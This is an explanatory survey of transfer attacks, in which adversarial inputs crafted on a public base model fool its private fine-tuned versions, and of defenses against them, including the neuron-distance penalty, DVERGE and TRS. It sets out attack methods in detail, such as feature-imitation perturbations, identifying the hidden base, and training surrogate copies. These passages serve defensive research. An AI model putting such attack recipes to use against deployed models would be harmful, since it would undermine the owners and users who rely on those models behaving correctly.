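# Defenses that separate a fine-tuned model from its public base

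## How a public base model helps attack its fine-tuned versions

A base model is a neural network that its makers have trained on a broad collection of data and then published. Anyone can download its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. When a suitable base exists, few organizations train a network from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune the base, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own, such as X-ray images or customer conversations. The owner of a fine-tuned model usually keeps its weights private and only lets outsiders send it inputs and see the outputs.

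Keeping a fine-tuned model's weights private gives less protection than one might expect if its base is public. An attacker can alter an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Such an input, called an adversarial example, might make an image classifier name the wrong animal or a chatbot answer a request it should refuse. The most efficient ways of finding adversarial examples use the model's own weights. In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks those weights develops the input on a different model, called a surrogate, and then sends it to the target. A fine-tuned model's public base is a very good surrogate and is free to download.

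Decoupling, as the term is used here, means changing a fine-tuned model so that attacks crafted on its base no longer work on it. Researchers have proposed penalizing resemblance to the base during training, starting again from random weights, and applying a secret transformation to the weights or the inputs. All of these methods have to undo the similarity to the base that ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place.

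### Why the two models stay alike

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. Fine-tuning starts from the base's weights and usually stays close to them. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur et al., 2020) found that models trained from the same pretrained weights make similar mistakes, compute similar features (the intermediate numbers from which a network builds its answer) and lie close together in weight space, while models trained from random weights have none of these similarities. According to *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019), weights stay near the pretrained starting point even when the new dataset looks quite different from the original, though *TLDChoiceNet* (2026) confirms that they move less when the two datasets are similar.

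Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how much fine-tuning changed each layer of three image models and found that the lowest layers, which detect edges and textures, changed least. To exploit this, they used only the base to compute a single faint pattern that increases the activity of its first layers, then added the pattern to test images for ten tasks on which the base had been fine-tuned. Average error rates rose to 72, 78 and 95 percent for the three bases. These rates somewhat overstate the effect because they include mistakes the models would have made anyway, but the attack used no knowledge of the tasks.

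The strongest attack on a public base is not necessarily the one that transfers best to its fine-tuned versions, so a defender who tests only ordinary attacks on the base may overestimate the defense. Ban and Dong compared their attack with an older method that looks for the pattern that best fools the base on its own task, which here was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On one base, the older method caused 88 percent error on ImageNet but only 44 percent on the fine-tuned models, while the simplest version of Ban and Dong's attack caused 37 percent on ImageNet and 67 percent after fine-tuning. Training for longer did not help the defender either. On one dataset, a model got 55 percent of the perturbed images right after five passes through the data but only 29 percent by the nineteenth, even though its accuracy on ordinary inputs had risen by 1.6 points.

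Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, got higher rates by computing a separate perturbation for each image and searching for the layers of the base where the perturbation did the most damage. Across three kinds of pretraining and ten datasets, the fine-tuned models misclassified 93 percent of attacked images on average, again counting all errors. The average was about 95 percent for LoRA and AdaptFormer, two cheaper methods that freeze the base's weights and train small additions to them. One would expect a higher rate for these methods if the attacks work because the fine-tuned models resemble the base.

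Success rates varied widely around these averages. The rate was only 37 percent against one base fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers. When Zheng and colleagues reran Ban and Dong's attack, it succeeded 95 percent of the time on the descendants of one base and 23 percent on those of another. When the base had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels), every attack they tried stayed below 30 percent after full fine-tuning and below 45 percent after LoRA.

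An attacker can also choose which wrong answer the fine-tuned model gives. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered images so that the base computed nearly the same features for them as for a picture the attacker had picked. After the whole network was fine-tuned, it still gave that picture's label to between 84 and 100 percent of the altered images, depending on the base. The networks were small by current standards.

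Is it the base that passes on the weakness, or would any model trained for the same task have it? Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, compared networks fine-tuned from an ImageNet base with networks of the same design trained from scratch. They attacked each one using its own weights. Some of their accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | From scratch, ordinary images | From scratch, attacked | Fine-tuned, ordinary images | Fine-tuned, attacked |
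|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 | 40.2 | 89.8 | 15.7 |
| Cars | 74.5 | 53.6 | 81.3 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 95.4 | 57.3 | 95.5 | 1.3 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 2.9 |

On Pets, starting from the base makes the classifier much better but also fragile. On CIFAR-10, it adds almost nothing to clean accuracy, and the model loses nearly all its resistance to attack. To find the source of the weakness, the team computed a perturbation using only the base. It badly hurt the fine-tuned models but hardly affected the ones trained from scratch. On most of the datasets, the fine-tuned model's features were also more similar to the base's than to those of the model trained from scratch on the same task.

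*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion about overall fragility. In its experiments, mostly on small images of digits, fine-tuning made models harder to attack through their own weights. On one task, accuracy under attack rose from 51 to 85 percent. The two studies used different datasets and networks, and it is not clear which difference explains the disagreement. They agree, however, that attacks transfer from the base to its fine-tuned versions. Under attacks crafted on the base, one fine-tuned digit classifier kept 17.5 percent accuracy, while an independently trained one stayed above 80 percent. At that strength, the attacks crafted on the base did more harm than the same one-step method applied to the target's own weights. A model can therefore be fairly robust in general and still be vulnerable to attacks crafted on its base.

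The evidence is more mixed for models that handle language. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that adversarial images made on a base vision-language model often fail against fully fine-tuned versions of it, unless the attacker designs them to survive fine-tuning. For text models, *One Leak Away* (2025) finds that attacks made on a model's own base transfer to it better than attacks made on unrelated models. Access to the base helps the attacker, but how much depends on the attack.

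### The condition for transfer

A short calculation shows what a defense has to change. Take an input x and let L(x) be the target's loss on it. The gradient g is a list with one entry for each number in the input (each pixel value, for an image), and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. For a small perturbation d, the loss is approximately

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + d · g

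where d · g multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. An attacker with the target's weights would point d along g. An attacker with only the base computes the base's gradient b instead, and the best perturbation of size e that b suggests is d = e × b / |b|, where |b| is the length of b. Put this into the first formula and the rise in the target's loss is

rise ≈ e × (b · g) / |b| = e × |g| × cos θ

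where θ is the angle between the two gradients. This derivation comes from Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. The length of the base's gradient has dropped out. What remains is the size of the perturbation, the length of the target's gradient, and the cosine, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In experiments on handwritten digits the same authors found that the cosine between two models' gradients tracked how much of a direct attack's damage a transferred attack could do.

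Suppose the loss must rise by 1 before the target changes its answer, the target's gradient has length 4, and the attacker may use perturbations of size 0.5. Then 0.5 × 4 × cos θ must be at least 1, where θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The attack therefore transfers if the cosine is at least 0.5, which means an angle of 60 degrees or less. If the target's gradient has length 2 instead, the required cosine is 1, so the attack succeeds only if the surrogate's gradient points in the same direction as the target's. If the target's gradient is shorter than 2, no perturbation of size 0.5 works.

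A defender can therefore either change the direction of the target's gradient so it aligns less with the base's, which is decoupling, or make the gradient smaller, which is the aim of adversarial training and what people usually mean by robustness. A smaller gradient helps against every attacker, while decoupling helps only against those who rely on a surrogate whose gradient still points in the old direction.

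The defense may also have to turn the target's gradient very far from the base model's. If the target's gradient has length 40 instead of 4, a cosine of 0.05 is enough for the attack in the example to work. That is an angle of about 87 degrees, so the attack would still transfer even though the two models would look almost unrelated by this measure. Long gradients are common in models with many inputs, because the effects of thousands of tiny changes add up. The attacker can also use a larger perturbation, since doubling e halves the cosine required, but someone is then more likely to notice it.

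The formula is a first-order approximation, so it holds when the perturbation is small or the loss surface is nearly flat around the input. It can fail when a defense flattens the loss immediately around each input but leaves it steep a little farther out, because the measured gradient is then small even though the model is still easy to fool. It can also fail for most strong attacks, which take many steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) shows that the surrogate's and target's gradients can become less aligned as the steps proceed, so a high cosine similarity at the start may overstate how well the attack will transfer.

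The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes that the attacker follows the gradient of the base's loss, and an attacker can use other methods. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024), which studies a public model that outlines objects in images, shows that fine-tuning makes the best attack direction on the base deviate from the best one on its descendant. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for video models in *From Pretrain to Pain*. Fine-tuning slightly changes the derivative of each layer, and these changes compound because the full gradient is a product of the layers' derivatives. They describe the resulting misalignment as severe, but their attack on the base's features, designed with that misalignment in mind, cut a fine-tuned action detector's score from 53.2 to 3.1 out of 100. A low cosine between loss gradients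 is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is safe from attacks built on its base. For text, the formula is only an analogy, because an attacker has to swap whole words or word pieces and cannot move a small distance along a gradient.

### Four attackers

Whether a defense works depends on what the attacker has, and four cases cover the experiments in this field.

The base-only attacker has downloaded the base and knows or guesses that the target was fine-tuned from it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) assumes such an attacker, who crafts inputs on a public model and hopes they will work on anything built from it. The defender in that paper cannot influence how the base was made but fully controls the fine-tuning. Most of the attacks described so far need only the base and some images.

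The surrogate-training attacker knows how the defense works, fine-tunes copies of the base, and applies the defense to them. This attack is the most important test for decoupling. A defense that follows a fixed recipe may turn the gradients of the attacker's copy in much the same direction as the target's. The relevant measure is then the cosine similarity between the copy's gradients and the target's, however far both models have moved from the base. A defense that depends on a random secret should produce a different result on each run, but only measurement can show whether the results differ enough to protect the target.

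This attacker's main difficulty is data. Lu and colleagues point out that imitating the target is hard without the dataset its owner used. The difficulty probably varies by task. On handwritten digits, Demontis and colleagues found that surrogates trained on a fifth of the available data worked about as well as those trained on all of it. A copy fine-tuned on the wrong data can be a worse surrogate than the direct parent. In the digit experiments of Zhang, Song and colleagues, the target kept 71 percent accuracy under attacks from a sibling model, fine-tuned from a shared base on a different set of digits, but only 17.5 percent under attacks from a parent.

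The querying attacker can do all this and can also send inputs to the target and adjust them based on its outputs. With enough queries, this attacker can estimate the target's gradient without a surrogate. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* notes that such methods often need thousands of queries per adversarial example, so a simple rate limit hampers them, and that starting from a transfer attack makes them much more efficient. Decoupling may raise the number of queries this attacker needs without preventing the attack, so an evaluation should report how many queries it allowed.

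The weight-reading attacker has the protected weights, because they leaked or because the model runs on a device the attacker owns. This attacker needs no surrogate, so the cosine is 1. In the example above, the loss would rise by 2, twice what the attack requires. Changing the gradient's direction gives no protection, and only reducing its length helps. Secret transformations of the weights are a partial exception, since the attacker may see the transformed weights but lack the key needed to use them.

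An adaptive attacker knows how the defense works, but not its secret key, and designs the attack for that defense. Such an attacker can have any of these four levels of access. Published defenses have often failed against adaptive attacks, so the weakest evidence for a defense is a result against an attacker who has only the base model and doesn't know about the defense.

### What counts as a success

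The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, but researchers disagree about which inputs to count, and the choice can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an undefended model correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images, and an attack makes it fail on 45 of those 90. A defended model correctly classifies only 60 of the 100, and the attack makes it fail on 15 of those 60. Assume that images a model already misclassified stay misclassified.

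The attack's success rate over the images each model first got right falls from 45/90 (50 percent) without the defense to 15/60 (25 percent) with it, so the defense appears to halve the danger. Over all 100 attempts, however, both models make 55 errors (10 + 45 undefended, 40 + 15 defended), so the defense appears to do nothing, because its lower clean accuracy offsets its added resistance. The first count isolates the effect of the attack, and the second describes what a user would experience with every input under attack. Both counts are correct, but readers need the clean accuracy to interpret either one properly.

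Ban and Dong count every error on the test set as a success, as do Zheng and colleagues, so a model that misclassifies a tenth of ordinary images has a success rate of about 10 percent before any attack. On their question-answering tasks, Lu and colleagues count only correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones. Lei and colleagues' targeted rate is the share of all altered images that receive the attacker's chosen label. With ten equally common classes, that rate is about 10 percent for an accurate model under no attack. Zhang, Sang and colleagues use a decline ratio, which is the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. For the two models above, it gives 50 and 25 percent, the same as counting over images first classified correctly.

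The success rate of a transfer attack can be calculated over all attempts or only over those that fool the base. Suppose an attacker makes 100 adversarial examples, and 50 of them fool the base. Of those, 25 also fool the target, and the other 50 examples fool neither model. The success rate is 25 percent over all attempts, which measures how often this attacker gets through. It is 50 percent over the attempts that fool the base, which measures how closely the target shares the base's weaknesses.

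## Penalizing resemblance to the base: the neuron-distance defense

*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of training a fine-tuned model to differ from its base. The paper describes an attack on fine-tuned image classifiers and proposes defenses against it. The attack works best when the owner copies every layer of the base except the last, freezes the copies, and trains only a new final layer.

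Suppose the fine-tuned model recognizes faces, and the attacker wants it to mistake one person for another. The attacker runs a photo of the second person (call it the guide image) through the base and records the activations, the numbers that the neurons output, at layer K, the last layer the fine-tuned model copied. The attacker then alters the photo of the first person until it produces nearly the same activations:

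minimize ‖B(x′) − B(t)‖ while d(x′, x) < P

Here B gives the base's activations at layer K, t is the guide image, x and x′ are the original and altered photos, and d measures visible change, which must stay below a limit P. The layers after K receive only layer K's output, so if the match is perfect, the fine-tuned model must give x′ and t the same label, whatever its private layers contain. Lei and colleagues' 2026 targeted attack works on much the same principle.

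In 1,000 targeted attempts on a face recognizer, 92.6 percent of the altered photos got the guide image's label. All 1,000 attempts succeeded in a separate untargeted run, where any wrong label counted and the attacker could pick the most promising of five guide images. Ordinary attacks on the base's own classifier fooled the fine-tuned models less than 0.3 percent of the time.

Retraining more layers sometimes stopped the attack. Targeted success was only 1.1 percent on a flower classifier whose owner had retrained every layer. But when Wang and colleagues followed a tutorial for the programming library PyTorch and retrained a whole network briefly at a low learning rate, the attack still succeeded 87.4 percent of the time. *Renofeation* (2020), which proposes starting from random weights instead, also found that an attack designed for frozen layers can fool models whose owners retrained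 every layer. Owners therefore can't count on fine-tuning to distance their models from the base.

### Forcing the activations apart

The neuron-distance defense starts from a finished fine-tuned model, unfreezes all its layers, and retrains it on the same private data. Training still minimizes cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The new element is a constraint:

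Σ ‖w ∘ (B(x) − F(x))‖ > D

F gives the fine-tuned model's activations at layer K, and the sum runs over the training images. The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The list w has one weight per neuron, equal to the total absolute strength of that neuron's connections to the next layer, so a difference in an influential neuron counts for more. The owner chooses the threshold D.

In practice, the constraint becomes a penalty added to the loss, proportional to the square of how far the distance falls short of D. If D is 10 and the current distance is 7, the shortfall is 3 and the penalty is proportional to 9. The penalty disappears once the distance reaches 10, and training can then optimize for accuracy alone. Wang and colleagues suggest raising D for as long as accuracy stays acceptable. They also found that the layers before K moved away from the base, although the constraint applies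 only to layer K.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) reran the defense to compare it with their own in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*. The first two rows below show the original results, and the last two show the rerun. All figures are percentages, before and after the defense.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
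| Faces of 65 people | 98.55 → 95.69 | 92.6 → 30.87 | 100 → 91.45 |
| Irises of 1,000 people | 88.27 → 91.0 | 100 → 12.6 | 100 → 94.83 |
| Faces of 83 people | 98.1 → 95.1 | 92.5 → 20.6 | 99.8 → 79.0 |
| Traffic signs | 96.5 → 94.0 | 43.5 → 8.4 | 95.2 → 62.7 |

The loss of accuracy is modest, and on irises accuracy rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the retraining finding a better solution. Training took about ten times as long, with the face model taking two hours instead of the usual several minutes. This training is done only once, and Wu and colleagues needed only about 25 minutes on one graphics card.

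A shortage of data may be a bigger obstacle. Wu and colleagues report that the defense sometimes doesn't suit small datasets, because it retrains the whole network. Even in ordinary fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues found that a face recognizer trained on 50 photos per person instead of 90 had only 19.1 percent accuracy when two more layers were unfrozen, compared with 97.69 percent when they stayed frozen. The defense may therefore be hard to use for owners with little data, who have the most reason to start from a public base.

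It is harder to determine how much of the protection comes from the distance term, because the "before" models for faces and irises had frozen layers. The comparison therefore combines the effects of unfreezing those layers and adding the constraint. Unfreezing alone nearly eliminated targeted attacks on the flower model but had almost no effect in the PyTorch test. It was also a poor substitute for the defense on faces and irises, where ordinary fine-tuning of every layer gave only 75.85 percent and 81.72 percent accuracy, well below the defended models.

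The objective also has a gap. The attack needs two images that match inside the base to also match inside the fine-tuned model, and a large distance between the models doesn't prevent this. Suppose layer K has two neurons, and the base's activations are (2, 5) for both the altered photo and the guide image. If retraining only adds 10 to each neuron's output, the fine-tuned model's activations are (12, 15) for both. The models are now about 14 units apart, but the next layer can subtract the 10s, and the attack works as before. The drop in targeted success shows that real training did more than this, but an owner can't infer safety from the distance alone.

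A more recent study, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), supports this. It reports that attacks built in a model's representation space (its internal activations) transfer only if the two models' representations are geometrically aligned. The shift in the example above leaves that geometry intact. The study also finds that attacks built on the input itself can transfer between models, so a defense that disrupts the imitation of activations may not stop other attacks. The attack by Wang and colleagues falls between the two categories, since it changes pixels to reach a chosen set of activations. They tested the defense only against this attack. It is unclear how well the defense would work against the later feature attacks of Ban and Dong or of Zheng and colleagues, which don't need to imitate any particular image.

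### Why untargeted attacks survive

On the 65-person face task, targeted success fell by 62 percentage points and untargeted success by less than 9. A targeted attack has to make the model choose one particular class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. If a defense made the model give each altered photo one of the 65 names at random, targeted success would be 1 in 65, or about 1.5 percent, but untargeted success would be 98.5 percent. To stop untargeted attacks, the defended model has to keep giving the right answer, so the perturbation must have little effect on the model, and the neuron-distance objective doesn't require this.

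The iris result is a special case because the model is so sensitive to noise. Wang and colleagues found that randomly deleting 2 percent of the pixels cut its accuracy to 51.93 percent. Untargeted attacks on the undefended model succeeded nearly every time, even when they imitated the wrong layer. The 94.83 percent attack success rate that remained after the defense therefore probably reflects the model's fragility more than its resemblance to the base.

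The rerun by Wu and colleagues found larger drops in untargeted success, but the attack still worked on most attempts. The defense makes targeted attacks considerably harder, which hinders anyone trying to unlock another person's account. But an untargeted attack is enough for someone who only wants to keep a camera from recognizing them.

### Hiding which base the owner used

An attacker who doesn't know the base has to identify it first. Wang and colleagues did this with an image that drives the activations of a candidate base's last copied layer to zero. If the candidate is the true base, the same image makes the fine-tuned model's output depend only on a few constants in its final layer, and its scores are almost equal. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfectly equal scores and close to 1 when one score dominates. Across seven undefended models, the true base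 gave a coefficient of at most 0.058. After the defense, the true base gave more than 0.98 on faces and irises, so the test no longer worked.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, developed a stronger test that needs only the private model's top label. For each candidate base they created pairs of images, one real and one synthetic, that produce similar activations in that base. They sent both images to the private model and chose the candidate whose pairs most often received matching labels. With 100 pairs per candidate and seven candidates, they identified the base of all 126 undefended models that had frozen layers.

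They then tried the neuron-distance defense on 21 classifiers of small photographs. Instead of using a threshold, they subtracted a small multiple of the distance from the loss, so training kept rewarding extra distance however far apart the models already were. The test now identified the base of 7 models instead of all 21. Random guessing among seven candidates would get 3 right on average.

Average accuracy rose from 77.5 percent without the defense to 79.1 percent with it, but the undefended models had frozen layers, which was a poor choice for this task. In the same paper, models averaged about 87 percent when Chen and colleagues retrained only the last block of copied layers. The defense therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by around eight points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, though the training settings may have differed. The test of the defense also lacks a control with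 plain fine-tuning, which by itself tends to make the base harder to identify.

Chen and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, in which they built the image pairs from earlier layers, which they expected the retraining to have changed less. It did worse, identifying 5 of the 21. They suggested matching several layers at once, noted that this would take much more computation, and left adaptive attacks to future work.

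### Can an attacker repeat the training?

Wang and colleagues wrote that their defense has "no clear countermeasures", because attackers lack the private training data needed to reproduce the defended model. In the slides for their talk, they wrote more generally that the change to the model should be "unpredictable by the attacker".

A surrogate-training attacker knows the defense and applies it to copies of the base. The objective contains no secret key, but it sets a minimum distance from the base without specifying a direction, so the result may depend on the private data and on chance events in training. Two runs could end up far from each other as well as from the base, or both could move in the same direction because it is easiest. Wang and colleagues didn't compare separate runs, so it is an assumption that the attacker can't predict the result.

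The attacker doesn't need an exact reproduction either. Someone attacking a face recognizer could collect photos of other people, train several copies with different thresholds, and look for one altered photo that imitates the guide image in all of them. If the copies share something with the target that the base lacks, the attack should improve. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that fooled a group of models by optimizing against all of them together. Nobody appears to have published a test of this attack against the neuron-distance defense. Wu and colleagues reran the defense only against the original attack.

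The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' defense, which checks each answer with five small two-class classifiers and rejects the image if any of them disagrees. They make each classifier from the base by pruning the connections least active for its two classes. On faces, untargeted attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing of the defense, 40.0 percent when the attacker knew the method but not how much of each layer the owner had pruned, and 80.1 percent when the attacker had the exact pruned models. Targeted success rose less, from 6.1 to 10.1 and then 26.2 percent.

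So knowing the recipe helped a great deal, even without the secret settings. It's uncertain how far this carries over to the neuron-distance defense. Pruning applies a fixed rule to the base's activations, so two pruned models may resemble each other more than two models trained with the neuron-distance objective.

Lack of training data is an obstacle on some tasks, but an attacker may get around it by using the target's answers to label substitute data. Chen and colleagues sent photographs from a different dataset to undefended classifiers and trained copies on the answers. With 10,000 or more queries, copies that started from the correct base imitated the target more closely than copies that started from random weights. This advantage could shrink against a defended model, whose early layers no longer match the base. Still, the argument that attackers lack the data is much weaker if the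 owner allows 10,000 queries, whereas Wang and colleagues assumed the attacker could send only a few.

### Raising the learning rate instead

A simpler way to move a model away from its base is to fine-tune with a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger. Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, tried this on a fake-news detector fine-tuned from Google's public language model BERT. One of their attacks added sentences from a genuine article to fake ones, which moved BERT's representation of the text toward the genuine article's. The share of fake articles that the detector caught fell from 100 to 61 percent.

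Pal and Tople then raised BERT's learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.001, and the detector's accuracy on ordinary articles dropped from 92 to 70 percent. They argue that the change makes the attack harder, but they don't report its success rate afterwards, so it's unclear how much protection the change gives. The neuron-distance defense lowered accuracy on faces by about 3 points. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but one plausible reason for the gap is that large training steps can destroy the general knowledge that made the base worth using, while the neuron-distance objective lets training look for a way to reach a given distance with less loss of accuracy. Later methods, which penalize similar gradients instead of similar activations, are also designed to be selective about what they change.

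These methods would probably not fix another weakness of the fake-news detector. In its training data, 72 percent of genuine articles reached BERT's maximum input length, compared with 45 percent of fake ones, and the model learned to treat short articles as fake. Shortening genuine articles cut its accuracy on them from around 90 percent to 12 percent. The model learned this shortcut from the owner's data, so a model trained on the same articles from a different starting point could learn it too, and an attacker could exploit it without using BERT.

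## Training for different weaknesses: DVERGE, TRS and Snare

The neuron-distance defense uses a divergence objective, a term in the training loss that rewards differing from the base. This term measures the difference in activations, which can be large without stopping an attack, as in the earlier example where retraining added 10 to each neuron's output. Reordering a layer's neurons along with their connections also changes the activations but not the network's output or gradient, so every adversarial example still works.

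Measurements on real networks support this. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes experiments with CKA, a popular score of how similar two networks' activations are. Researchers took two identical sets of activations and brought the score almost to zero by moving the activations for a single example. They could also change the scores of several layers to values chosen in advance, with almost no change in the models' behavior. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that activations converted from one network's form to another's can work well enough to do the task and still get a much lower CKA score.

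Two methods for training ensembles act on the weaknesses more directly. An ensemble is a group of models that classify an input together, usually by averaging their outputs. If each member has different weaknesses, an attack that fools one should not fool the others, so the group can be robust even though every member is fragile. Stopping attacks from transferring between members is similar to stopping them from transferring from a base model to its fine-tuned versions.

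### DVERGE: learning to resist another model's mistakes

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that image classifiers rely partly on non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the labels, but people can't interpret them and small perturbations can change them. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

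To find the features that one member uses, DVERGE takes two training images, say a dog and a ship. It alters the ship slightly until the member's activations at some layer nearly match those for the dog:

minimize ‖f(z) − f(x)‖² while every pixel of z stays within e of the ship image

Here f gives the member's activations, x is the dog and z is the altered ship. This is essentially the imitation attack that Wang and colleagues used against fine-tuned models. A person still sees z as a ship, but the member classifies it as a dog. DVERGE then trains every other member to label it a ship. The members take turns, so each learns to resist images crafted on all the others. DVERGE picks the layer at random for each pass through the data.

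Yang and colleagues first considered maximizing the other members' loss on the label "dog", which is higher the less they share the weakness. That loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge, whereas training them to predict the correct label sets a definite goal. DVERGE resembles adversarial training, but in adversarial training a model learns from attacks on itself and has to give up its own non-robust features. A DVERGE member can keep some of these features, as long as they differ from those of the other members.

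In a three-member DVERGE ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, only 3 to 6 percent of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another. With GAL, an earlier method by Kariyappa and Qureshi that penalizes the cosine similarity between members' gradients, more than 80 percent of attacks still transferred between two of the three members. DVERGE did worse in a five-member ensemble trained with larger perturbations, where, for one pair of members, 79 percent of the adversarial examples made on the first fooled the second.

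The researchers also attacked whole ensembles. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of ensembles of eight models when attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the two transfer tests, an image counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 attacked versions of it correctly.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attacks from ordinary ensembles | Attacks from copies of the defense | Attacks using the ensemble's own weights |
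|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0 | – | 0 |
| GAL | 92.4 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| DVERGE | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 79.4 | 74.9 | – | 48.9 |

DVERGE lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points, compared with 15 for adversarial training, and gives much of the same protection against attackers who use ordinary surrogates. It saves little computation over adversarial training. Training three members took 10.5 hours with DVERGE, 11.5 hours with adversarial training and one hour with ordinary training.

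The fourth column matters most for decoupling. It covers an attacker who knew the defense and trained separate ensembles with it, which cut DVERGE's accuracy from 65 to 32 percent. The attacker did this without the target's weights, so a fair amount of what DVERGE does to a model must be reproducible. Attacks that used the ensemble's own weights lowered accuracy further, so some protection did survive.

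### TRS: turning the gradients apart and smoothing them

*TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains why GAL performs poorly even though the calculation for small perturbations suggests that an attack shouldn't transfer between models whose gradients are at right angles. Two classifiers can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere while their decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted label changes, lie very close together. The boundaries are then like two staircases that climb the same hillside out of step, so that one rises wherever the other runs level. Their directions differ by 90 degrees everywhere, but anything that moves far enough across the hillside crosses both.

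This can happen only if the gradients change direction over short distances. Here, a model is smooth if its gradient changes slowly as the input changes. Moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient by at most β × r, where β is a constant, so a smaller β means a smoother model.

Yang, Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often a targeted attack transfers. They count a transfer when both models classify the original input correctly and both give the altered input the attacker's chosen label. The probability is at most

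(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − eB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βe²)

The numerator adds the two models' average losses on ordinary inputs. In the denominator, ℓ is the smallest loss that either model has on the attacker's label for any unaltered input, so it is large when both models give that label a very low probability. The perturbation has size e, and B is the greatest length of either model's gradient. S is the highest cosine similarity between the two gradients at any input. The result applies only when the denominator is positive.

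The square root comes from the attacker's best compromise between the two models, which is a perturbation that points halfway between their gradients. If the gradients are at right angles, this perturbation lies 45 degrees from each and raises each model's loss by 71 percent as much as a perturbation designed for that model alone. So even perpendicular gradients leave considerable room for attacks on both models.

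As an invented example, suppose both average losses are 0.1, ℓ is 4, e is 0.5 and B is 2. If β is 1 and the gradients point the same way (S = 1), at most 11 percent of attacks transfer. Making the gradients perpendicular (S = 0) lowers this limit only to 10 percent. If the gradients are perpendicular but β is 7, the limit is 37 percent. The real rates could be much lower than these limits, but low gradient similarity guarantees very little without smoothness.

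TRS therefore adds two penalties to the training loss for each pair of members:

a × |cos θ| + b × (the largest value of |g₁| + |g₂| near the input)

Here θ is the angle between the members' gradients g₁ and g₂, and a and b set the strength of each penalty. The first penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine because minimizing the plain cosine would push the gradients in opposite directions, making the two models contradict each other. For the second, training searches near each image for the point where the gradients are longest and shortens them there. It targets gradient length because β is hard to control directly and shorter gradients tend to make a network smoother.

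When Yang, Li and colleagues removed the smoothness penalty from TRS, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard multi-step attack fell from 50.5 percent to zero. Shortening the gradients only at the training images, without searching nearby points, gave 15.7 percent. The attacker in these tests used the ensemble's own weights, so the results don't isolate transfer. Much of TRS's benefit may be ordinary robustness from shorter gradients. The researchers found that the smoothness penalty contributed slightly more than the similarity penalty.

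TRS resisted attacks from ordinary surrogates better than DVERGE when perturbations were large. With changes of up to 0.06 per pixel, it kept over 25 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the other ensembles in the comparison stayed below 6 percent.

### What changes when one model is a fixed public base

An owner could try either method by treating the base as one member and the fine-tuned model as the other. But the base can't change, because the attacker already has a copy.

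DVERGE then becomes much simpler. The owner crafts adversarial examples on the base and trains the fine-tuned model to label them correctly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish DVERGE from an earlier method by Tramèr and colleagues, which trains a model on adversarial examples crafted on a fixed set of pretrained models. In DVERGE, all members of the ensemble are trained, so the useful non-robust features can be split among them. Here the base stays fixed, so the fine-tuned model would have to learn different features or do without them, and it starts training with the base's features already in place. This might reduce accuracy more than DVERGE does in an ensemble.

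The owner also loses the benefit of averaging. An attack that fools one member of a DVERGE ensemble may still fail because the other members' predictions can outweigh the wrong one, but a single fine-tuned model has no other models to correct its mistakes.

Perhaps the most serious problem, which the neuron-distance defense shares, is that nothing separates the target from the attacker's copies. Training an ensemble pushes every pair of members apart, but with a fixed base, the target and a copy could both move away from it in the same direction. The drop from 65 to 32 percent in the DVERGE experiment shows that copying a defense can help an attacker even when its training updates several models. An owner could train some practice copies and push the target away from those as well, but would need to test the result against copies left out of training.

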